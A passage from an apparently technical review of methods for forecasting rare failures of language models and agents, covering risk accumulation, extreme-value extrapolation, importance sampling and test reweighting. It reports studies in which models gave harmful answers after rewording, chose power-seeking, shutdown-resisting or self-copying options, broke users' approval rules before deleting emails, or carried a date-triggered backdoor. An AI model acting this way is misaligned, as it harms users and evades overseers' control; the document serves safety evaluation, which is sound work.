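When there are several chances per task, uneven risk also makes the number of failures harder to predict. In 1,000 tasks of 200 steps, the expected number of failures is 200 in both of the cases above. With even risk, the standard deviation is 14, so the count will usually be between about 170 and 230. With uneven risk, the standard deviation is 64 and the usual range is about 75 to 325. The spread is even wider if an update makes the model fail for all users at once.

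A small test can easily miss risk that is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.1% per step, and a developer tests 100 tasks of 200 steps each, or 20,000 steps. If every step carries the same risk, about 20 steps should fail, and the chance of seeing no failures is about one in 500 million. If all the risk is in 1% of tasks, there is a 37% chance that the test includes none of those tasks and finds no failures. Applying the rule of three to 20,000 steps without a failure would then give an upper bound of 0.015% per step, well below the true average. Applying it to 100 tasks without a failure gives an upper bound of 3% of tasks, which correctly allows for the true 1%.

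### Repeated attempts at the same request

Users ask chatbots to regenerate answers, and software often retries automatically. For a request with elicitation probability p, the chance that k independent attempts never produce the undesired behaviour is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k.

The decline is often much slower, however, when averaged over many requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that have never failed by the same factor.

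The derivation starts from the density f(p) of elicitation probabilities across requests. The average share that has never failed after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, requests with p well above 1/k have almost all failed, so only very small values of p contribute. For these, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = pk then gives

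C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) doesn't depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density must have this form near zero.

The table compares two hypothetical models that each fail on 1% of first attempts. In the first model, every request has an elicitation probability of 1%. In the second model, the probabilities follow a Beta(0.3, 29.7) distribution, which has many values close to zero and gives b = 0.3.

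| Attempts per request | Requests that have failed, equal probabilities | Requests that have failed, varying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 66% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 83% |

With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have never failed. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,000 times as many attempts.

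Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws to two existing datasets, each with up to 10,000 attempts per item. For correct answers to 128 mathematics problems, b was between 0.19 and 0.37 across seven small models. For 159 harmful requests, it was between 0.26 and 0.49 across six commercial models that are now old. A seventh model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Every request succeeded on it within the attempt limit, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the decline.

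Ordinary use may not follow the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose items with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. The exponent also describes only the most resistant requests, whereas a forecast of worst-query risk depends on the largest elicitation probabilities.

### How agents' errors accumulate

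*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the way errors compound over long operation as an open question. The usual starting point is to assume that every step succeeds independently with probability p and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, and the number of steps at which success falls to a level s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would fall below 50% success at 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right would do so at 693.

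Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task in which the model had to look up a number in a list at each turn and add it to a running total. The best of seven open models got almost every first turn right, but its success over the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, partly because errors led to more errors. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided this. Of these, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

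Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured nine small or older models on four artificial tasks. The formula p^t, which assumes the same chance of success p at each of t steps, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. In a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links but 13% of the time with 16, where constant risk would give 76%.

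Mittal also projects success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100 steps, from an average reliability of 61% per step. If every step had a reliability of 61%, the success rate would be only 2% for 8 steps and almost zero for 100. The projections make more sense as averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, where nearly all the success at 100 steps comes from the most reliable combinations.

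The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter, since ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1.

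Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't infer this from the success curve, because differences in risk between tasks produce the same curve. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 50% risk of failure in every ten minutes and the other half have none. The agent completes 75% of ten-minute tasks and 62.5% of 20-minute tasks. The risk seems to fall from 25% in the first ten minutes to 17% in the next ten, although it is constant within every task.

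Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run succeeds or every run fails. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length, the share would be about 60%. Much of the risk therefore lies in particular combinations of agent and task, as in the uneven example.

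Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, completing a ten-minute task twice is as hard as completing a 20-minute task of the same kind once, but if it rises, the 20-minute task is harder. In METR's older dataset, the results suggested rising risk for all five of the most capable models. In the newer one, they suggested it for nine out of ten, but for none when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people, not estimated. Neither dataset showed clear evidence of falling risk for any model. An apparent rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest, so settling the question would require testing the same task at several lengths.

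Failures also depend on whether the agent notices its mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the original error in 95 failed runs. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, but with a small, constant risk per step it would have come about halfway. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also attributes long-task failures mainly to first errors that go unnoticed, rather than to how often errors occur.

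An agent's later steps can make an error worse or correct it, whereas comparing a biometric probe with more people can't undo a false match. A single error rate per step can also combine errors that behave differently. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that models became worse at recognising repeated records as the number of steps grew, but made no errors in keeping a count.

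### Unsafe actions in long conversations

The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. *TRACE* (2026) uses this rule, the union bound, which holds even if the turns aren't independent. For 200 turns with an average risk of 0.1%, the upper limit is 20%. The actual chance is 18% in the example where every turn has the same risk and 1% in the uneven example.

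In tests with simulated attackers, the risk of unsafe behaviour accumulates slowly in some cases and quickly in others. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The share of scenarios with unsafe behaviour rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to 76%. Part of the gap exists because some conversations ended before the limit, and uneven risk between scenarios probably explains much of it too.

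In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), the unsafe share rose from 5% with one turn to 22% with the full number of turns for GPT-4o, and from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the simulated user couldn't see the agent's previous replies, GPT-4o's share was only 11%. Adapting to those replies therefore doubled the rate, so a forecast based on independent repeats would have been too low.

Ordinary use can also become riskier as a conversation grows. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied users who set a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and returned to the task many turns later. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the conversation was short or the user repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only far back in a long conversation. The same action was riskier in a longer conversation, as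 if a matcher's false match rate increased with the size of its gallery.

Shen and colleagues also give a lower bound. If every safety-critical opportunity, such as a chance to delete an email, carries a risk of at least ε whatever has happened before, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^n

This doesn't require independence either, but every task must carry at least the minimum risk. In the uneven example, 99% of tasks have no risk, so ε and the bound are both zero.

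### Models without a threshold

When a gallery grows, the operator can raise the threshold to keep false positives rare and accept more misses. Most AI behaviour, such as inventing facts or deleting the wrong file, has no such threshold. A developer whose agent now takes 2,000 steps instead of 200 has to improve the model, limit the number of steps, or add checks.

Shen and colleagues tested a check that restores forgotten rules and inspects actions before the agent carries them out. Using it with GPT-5.5, they saw no violations in 103 scenarios run five times each. Counting each scenario once, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three. They acknowledge that blocking actions prevents the agent from completing some tasks.

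Safety classifiers, which are separate programs that score queries or answers for signs of harm, do have a threshold. If they check every step of a task, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, as the chance of a false match grows with the size of a biometric gallery. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps would interrupt 18% of harmless 200-step tasks, if its errors were independent. To reduce this to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the classifier flagged only about one harmless step in 20,000, and it would then miss more harmful ones. If the false alarms were concentrated in a few kinds of legitimate work, such as computer security, fewer tasks would be interrupted overall, but people doing that work could have nearly every long task stopped.

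## Can a thousand test queries forecast the worst of a billion?

The rule of three uses only the number of failures in a test, so a thousand queries without a failure give a very loose bound on failures in a billion. Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to failing. They use the queries that came closest to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

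### The method step by step

The first step is to estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its p is one in 10,000.

The second step converts each p into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 at one in 10,000, −1.53 at 1% and 0.37 at 50%. It has no upper limit, so the forecaster can extend a line through the scores to any length without predicting a probability above 100%.

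The third step is to rank the scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of m queries, the estimate of S at the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues don't state this formula, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports that it matches the points in their plot. With 1,000 test queries, an estimated 1 in 1,000 queries would therefore score above the highest test score, and about 1 in 100 would score above the tenth highest.

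The fourth step fits a straight line to those ten points by least squares:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the 1-in-n query, meaning the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

−log n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The paper's solution has log n − b, which must be a misprint for log n + b, because the printed version gives absurd results even for queries inside the test.

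The same forecast can be written without scores:

−log p = C × n^(1/a), where C = exp(b/a)

Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than 1 because a is negative. Jones and colleagues report this power law.

### An example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through p = 1 in a million for the 1-in-100 query and p = 1 in 10,000 for the 1-in-1,000 query. That tenfold step multiplies −log p by 2/3, from 13.8 to 9.2. Going from a thousand to a billion takes six more tenfold steps, so −log p becomes 9.2 × (2/3)^6, or 0.81, and p is 45%.

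If the 1-in-1,000 query had p = 1 in 100,000 instead, the factor would be 5/6. After six steps, −log p would be 3.86, so p would be 2%.

| Query | Forecast p, first test | Forecast p, second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | 0.13% |
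| 1 in 100 million | 30% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 45% | 2.1% |

If the developer had asked each query once, both tests would almost certainly have produced no failures. Yet someone who finds the worst query can expect it to cause a failure about half the time in the first case and about one time in fifty in the second. The misprinted formula would give 99% for the first test's 1-in-1,000 query, whose measured p was one in 10,000.

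### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Just as the average of many independent results tends towards a bell curve under the central limit theorem, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three shapes, if it converges at all. One shape applies when values have a fixed ceiling, and another when the tail is so heavy that the largest value can be far larger than all the others. The third, the Gumbel distribution, covers a wide range of cases in between.

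Far out in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries scoring above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount. If one query in 1,000 scores above −2.2 and one in 10,000 above −1.8, then about one in 100,000 should score above −1.4. A graph of the share against the threshold is a straight line if the share is on a logarithmic scale.

Jones and colleagues give a second reason for expecting the Gumbel shape, by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls along a roughly straight line. Picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, with a larger n like a longer search, so −log p might fall in a similar way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line is straight.

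The theory does not guarantee the straight tail that the method assumes. Many distributions, including the bell curve, have tails that bend even though their maxima tend towards the Gumbel shape. In a bell curve, one value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. On a logarithmic scale of probability, a straight line through those two points puts the 1-in-a-billion value at 7.7 standard deviations, while the true figure is 6.0. The bend causes little error over one or two tenfold steps, but the error builds up over the six steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion.

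### Forecasts of dangerous information

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. To save computation, they usually defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its next-word probabilities without sampling any answers.

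They then split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest p in the deployment set. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to calculate the expected maximum. The table also covers two other quantities they forecast and a second experiment on misaligned choices. It gives the average logarithmic error as a factor, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

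| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: p of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries with p above a set level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one incident | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: p of the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts with p above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

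The baseline does badly because it relies on ordinary queries, which reveal little about extreme ones. A moderate error in the worst p also becomes a huge error in the share of queries above a given level.

For the worst query, the line was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of forecasts across all combinations of test and deployment size, including tests of only 100 queries. The paper's introduction and Jones and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's website give 86%, which is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 100,000 queries per substance allow only one such split. If all 19 substances and four models were included, the 86% comes from 76 forecasts, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 76% to 92%.

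Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large errors probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average error in p itself was below two percentage points. Mistaking one chance in a trillion for one in a billion makes little practical difference, but it counts as an error of three orders of magnitude.

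The chance of at least one incident comes closest to what a developer usually wants to know. To simulate it, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary queries and the extended line for the rarest ones. They then combine these probabilities with the formula for unequal probabilities. They find that the chance of an incident can be high even when no single query has a high p, because many small probabilities add up.

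In a more realistic test, p was the share of sampled answers containing a key piece of harmful information. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts of the worst p were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave a factor of 3. In 75% of the cases where no test query had a p above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast was also above 50%. This figure doesn't count false alarms, so always predicting a p above 50% would score 100%.

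Estimating p from sampled answers adds another error. Suppose that all 1,000 test queries have a p of exactly 1%, and that the developer samples 100 answers to each. By chance, the ten highest estimates will lie between about 4% and 6%. Extending a line through them gives a p of roughly 30% for the 1-in-a-billion query, although the true worst is 1%. A developer can avoid this by sampling enough new answers to the top queries to separate real differences from noise, and estimating p from those answers alone.

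### Forecasts of misaligned choices

The second experiment used ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests. Companies that build products on a language model give it a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "act as a patient medical assistant." Jones and colleagues had a model write about 100,000 of these, covering 21 fields and 15 tones. They then gave 107 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each question, one answer showed power-seeking, resistance to being shut down, or an attempt to copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose that answer under a given system prompt.

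The line's forecasts of the worst p were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The summary on Anthropic's website highlights this result. But the average includes questions on which some system prompt in the test had already pushed p above 50%, which left little to forecast. On the remaining questions, the average error was 14 points for the line and 18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions at a time into one measure of a trait, the two methods were about equally accurate.

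They note that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect how it acts when it can choose freely. But the experiment shows that the method isn't limited to cases where people are trying to misuse a model.

### Too high on average

Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of the dangerous-information tests, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, but the line's bias is larger than that comparison suggests. The line estimates the p that one query in n exceeds. In a deployment of n queries, at least one exceeds that value with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, so a forecast of this value would be too low about 63% of the time even with perfect knowledge of the tail.

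Schwarzer and Niekum found where the bias comes from. The highest of 1,000 test scores is usually rarer than a 1-in-1,000 score, so placing it at that rank makes the fitted line rise too fast. The way the method fits the line, treating the ranks as uncertain and the scores as exact, makes the line steeper still. If the true tail is perfectly straight and the forecaster uses ten scores, the forecast for n queries is on average the expected worst score of a larger number:

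n × exp(0.318 × log R + 0.061)

where R is the deployment size divided by the test size. When R is 100, as in the paper's main example, a forecast for 100,000 queries is really one for about 460,000. When a developer goes from a thousand queries to a billion, R is a million, and the forecast is really one for about 86 billion. In the first numerical example, the average fitted line would then give about 72% for the 1-in-a-billion query instead of 45%.

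A different, classical fitting method removes this bias for straight tails. It assigns the i-th highest of m scores the depth 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m and fits a line to the scores against these depths by least squares. The forecast is the line's value at depth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. On a perfectly straight tail, this forecast is right on average for any test size, deployment size and number of scores.

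No fitting method removes the random error. Even on a perfectly straight tail, the best estimate of the slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. If the 1-in-1,000 query in the first example stays at one in 10,000 but the scores grow a third more slowly, the forecast for the 1-in-a-billion query drops from 45% to 16%. If they grow a third faster, it rises to 70%. The second example, with its 2%, is less than two standard errors from the first.

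### From 90,000 queries to a billion

For the worst query, Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 900 times as large as the test set, and only 90 times as large when the test set had 1,000 queries. For the chance of at least one incident, they went from 1,000 queries to 500,000, but by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. They argue that forecasting for billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". On that plot, going from a thousand to a billion is about three times as far as going from a thousand to 90,000, since it covers six factors of ten instead of about two. The line is also fitted to ten scores that span only one factor of ten. The paper reports that the overestimates grow with the length of the forecast.

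Biometrics gives some idea of what can happen when extrapolating this far. A model by Rocher and colleagues predicted identification accuracy fairly well when the gallery grew tenfold, but was little better than guessing when it grew a thousandfold, even though its curve had a theoretical basis.

A larger test helps more than a cleverer formula would. With ten million test queries, a forecast for a billion extrapolates by a factor of 100, which Jones and colleagues did check. Since the line uses only the highest scores, a developer can measure most queries roughly and use most of the computing on the few closest to failing. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast after release, as real queries arrive, so that it has less and less to extrapolate.

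### Rare kinds of queries

A straight line through the test scores can describe only the kinds of queries in the test. Suppose one real query in a million uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the trick, while a deployment of a billion queries contains about 1,000 that use it. If the test misses it, the ten highest test scores don't reflect it, so the forecast could be far too low even though the test and deployment queries come from the same source.

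More generally, if a kind of query makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that it is missing from m test queries but present among n real ones is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Any kind of query rarer than about one in 20,000 but more common than one in 330 million has a more than 90% chance of being absent from a thousand test queries and appearing among a billion real ones. A developer can test such a kind separately only if they suspect it exists.

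Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They defined p as the chance that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the median forecast was too low at at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest p was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

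This test was harder than the original. Each forecast used only 44 messages, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test and hardly counted as its tail. The deployment sizes were also the least favourable for each model. With larger tests, the direction of the error varied. For a score based on harmful words and deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The last two results are consistent with a tail that flattens as the scores approach a ceiling. The upward bias that Jones and colleagues observed therefore can't serve as a safety margin for other behaviours and queries.

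Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the power law may reflect how widely harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than it reflects the model. In the dangerous-information experiment, one language model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instructions. People would write a different mixture, and the tail of their queries might have a different slope, or it might bend where this one was straight.

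Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. An earlier attempt on those messages had left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

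Training on the risk score might also teach a model to misbehave in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version never leaked it.

### Measuring small elicitation probabilities

The accuracy of a fitted line depends on the accuracy of the elicitation probabilities used to fit it. Measuring the probability of one particular sentence misses other wordings that give the same information, while sampling full answers takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues address this problem.

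Their repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests covered three models besides the two already described. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | At least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers to each request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them once each request had over 1,000 answers.

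To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They take answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and then correct for the alteration. For a request c and k sampled answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

(1/k) × the sum over all answers of [P(xᵢ | c)/Q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Here P is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, Q is the probability that the altered model would, and h is 1 if the grader judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that the altered model is a thousand times as likely to give as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

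Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the altered model does so half the time. If the ratio P/Q is the same for every harmful answer, it is 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, and matching that precision would take about five million answers.

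In practice the ratios vary enormously from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. The actual reduction in samples was therefore much smaller, with the method needing 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling. With 500 samples, it could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 innocent questions.

The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered model very rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives, nearly all samples will miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. Stable results from 500 samples don't rule this out.

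Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling. The accuracy of these low estimates matters for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, because the slope of the line depends on small probabilities as well as larger ones.

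The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. Pernice and Aranguri have a variant that measures the behaviour in versions of a model where it is common, then extrapolates to the original, where it is rare. They started with requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 tries and tried to identify those that produced one at least once in 100,000. On one small model, their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it outperformed importance sampling. It relies on another empirical straight-line relationship, which they say may not hold elsewhere.

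### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was five in a trillion in the original wording and 0.15% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to check directly, but the general pattern held when they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests. In the original wording, 11% of the requests produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 5% from Phi-4 and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B. In the worst rewording, the shares were 61%, 31% and 64%.

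An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a test with one wording per topic can miss most of the tail. If users phrase a request in thousands of ways, the worst phrasings will matter more than the one the test's author chose. Adding rewordings to a test helps measure each topic's tail, but because they are related, they provide less information than the same number of unrelated queries.

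Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n independent queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings, about 2,300, and the forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. The random split made this easier because nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the forecasts were tested on new wordings much more than on new topics.

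The paper refers to extreme value theory, but this forecast uses only the values seen in the test and doesn't extend the tail beyond them. If no test query exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however large n is. By the rule of three, if none of 2,300 independent queries exceeds τ, up to 0.13% of all queries could still exceed it, or 1.3 million in a billion. The method is therefore suitable for deployments about the same size as the test. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding importance-sampling estimates into the straight-line forecast, but they did not try it.

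### Searching for failures instead of extrapolating

An earlier approach was to look for the queries that cause rare failures and then work out how common those queries are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this to very small models with one to four layers. The Alignment Research Center's post about the same work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, defines the task as estimating the chance that a random input from a known source leads to an output with some property, when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling. In the experiments, the property was that the model's most likely next word was a particular rare one.

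Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare word and weights each by how likely it was to turn up by chance. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the values that would produce the rare word. Both outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling worked best.

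Hilton (2025) nevertheless argued in *Low probability estimation* that methods which examine a model's internals are more promising for the worst cases. He gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search would miss the failure if it never tried the right input, but the model's internals might show that the failure was possible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returned to the same task, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and identified a weakness in the method based on internal values. The method splits those values into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. In general the two parts are only uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased.

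Searching works well when the source of the queries is fully known. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on simple benchmark questions built from templates, learned which questions were most likely to cause errors, and concentrated the testing on those. It measured error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 100 million questions to be that precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

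*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged method for estimating how often rare behaviour occurs. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, the prompts left after six stages are in the top millionth. The method needs only the model's answers, and it used as few as 200 to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long responses.

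This replaces one long extrapolation with several short measurements, but each stage must preserve the relative frequencies of the prompts it keeps. Eshra and colleagues can ensure this because they generate prompts from a mathematical formula, but nobody has such a formula for the messages people send to chatbots. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

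## What if real queries differ from test queries?

Safety tests usually contain a far larger share of hard prompts than real traffic does, so developers have to either correct the measured failure rate for the difference or take their test queries from real traffic.

### Reweighting a test set

Suppose that half the prompts in a test are hard, meaning that someone wrote them to provoke a failure, and the other half are ordinary. The model fails on 10% of the hard prompts and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, so its failure rate on the whole test is about 5%. If hard prompts make up only 0.1% of real queries, the failure rate in use is

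0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.01% = 0.02%

which is 250 times lower. For a billion queries, the forecast falls from 50 million incidents to 200,000. About half of those come from ordinary prompts, even though the model almost never fails on them.

Statisticians call such groups strata. If stratum s makes up a share w_s of real queries, and the model fails on a share p_s of the m_s test queries from it, then

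failure rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

standard error = √(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/m₂ + …)

The National Physical Laboratory made the same correction when it reweighted its face recognition results to match the population of England and Wales.

Reweighting can leave the estimate very imprecise. With 500 prompts of each kind, the test would probably find about 50 failures among the hard prompts and none among the ordinary ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate on ordinary prompts could be as high as 0.6%. Since ordinary prompts make up nearly all real queries, the upper bound after reweighting is also about 0.6%, or 6 million incidents in a billion queries. This bound is 30 times the true number. Testing more hard prompts would hardly lower it.

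For a fixed number of tests, dividing them among the strata in proportion to w_s√(p_s(1 − p_s)) gives the most precise estimate. In this example, only 3% of the tests would go to hard prompts, and the estimate would be as precise as one from a random sample of real queries nearly twice as large. The advantage is much greater when nearly all failures come from one small group that the tester can identify in advance.

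The developer also has to measure what share of real queries each type makes up. If hard prompts were 0.5% of real queries instead of 0.1%, the failure rate in use would be 0.06%, three times as high. If a program that sorts real queries mislabeled one ordinary query in a thousand as hard, it would raise the apparent share of hard ones from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

### Weights for single queries

When queries don't fall into neat groups, a tester can give each one its own importance weight:

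w(x) = (frequency of x in real use)/(frequency of x in the test)

failure rate in use ≈ (1/m) × the sum of w(x) over the test queries that failed

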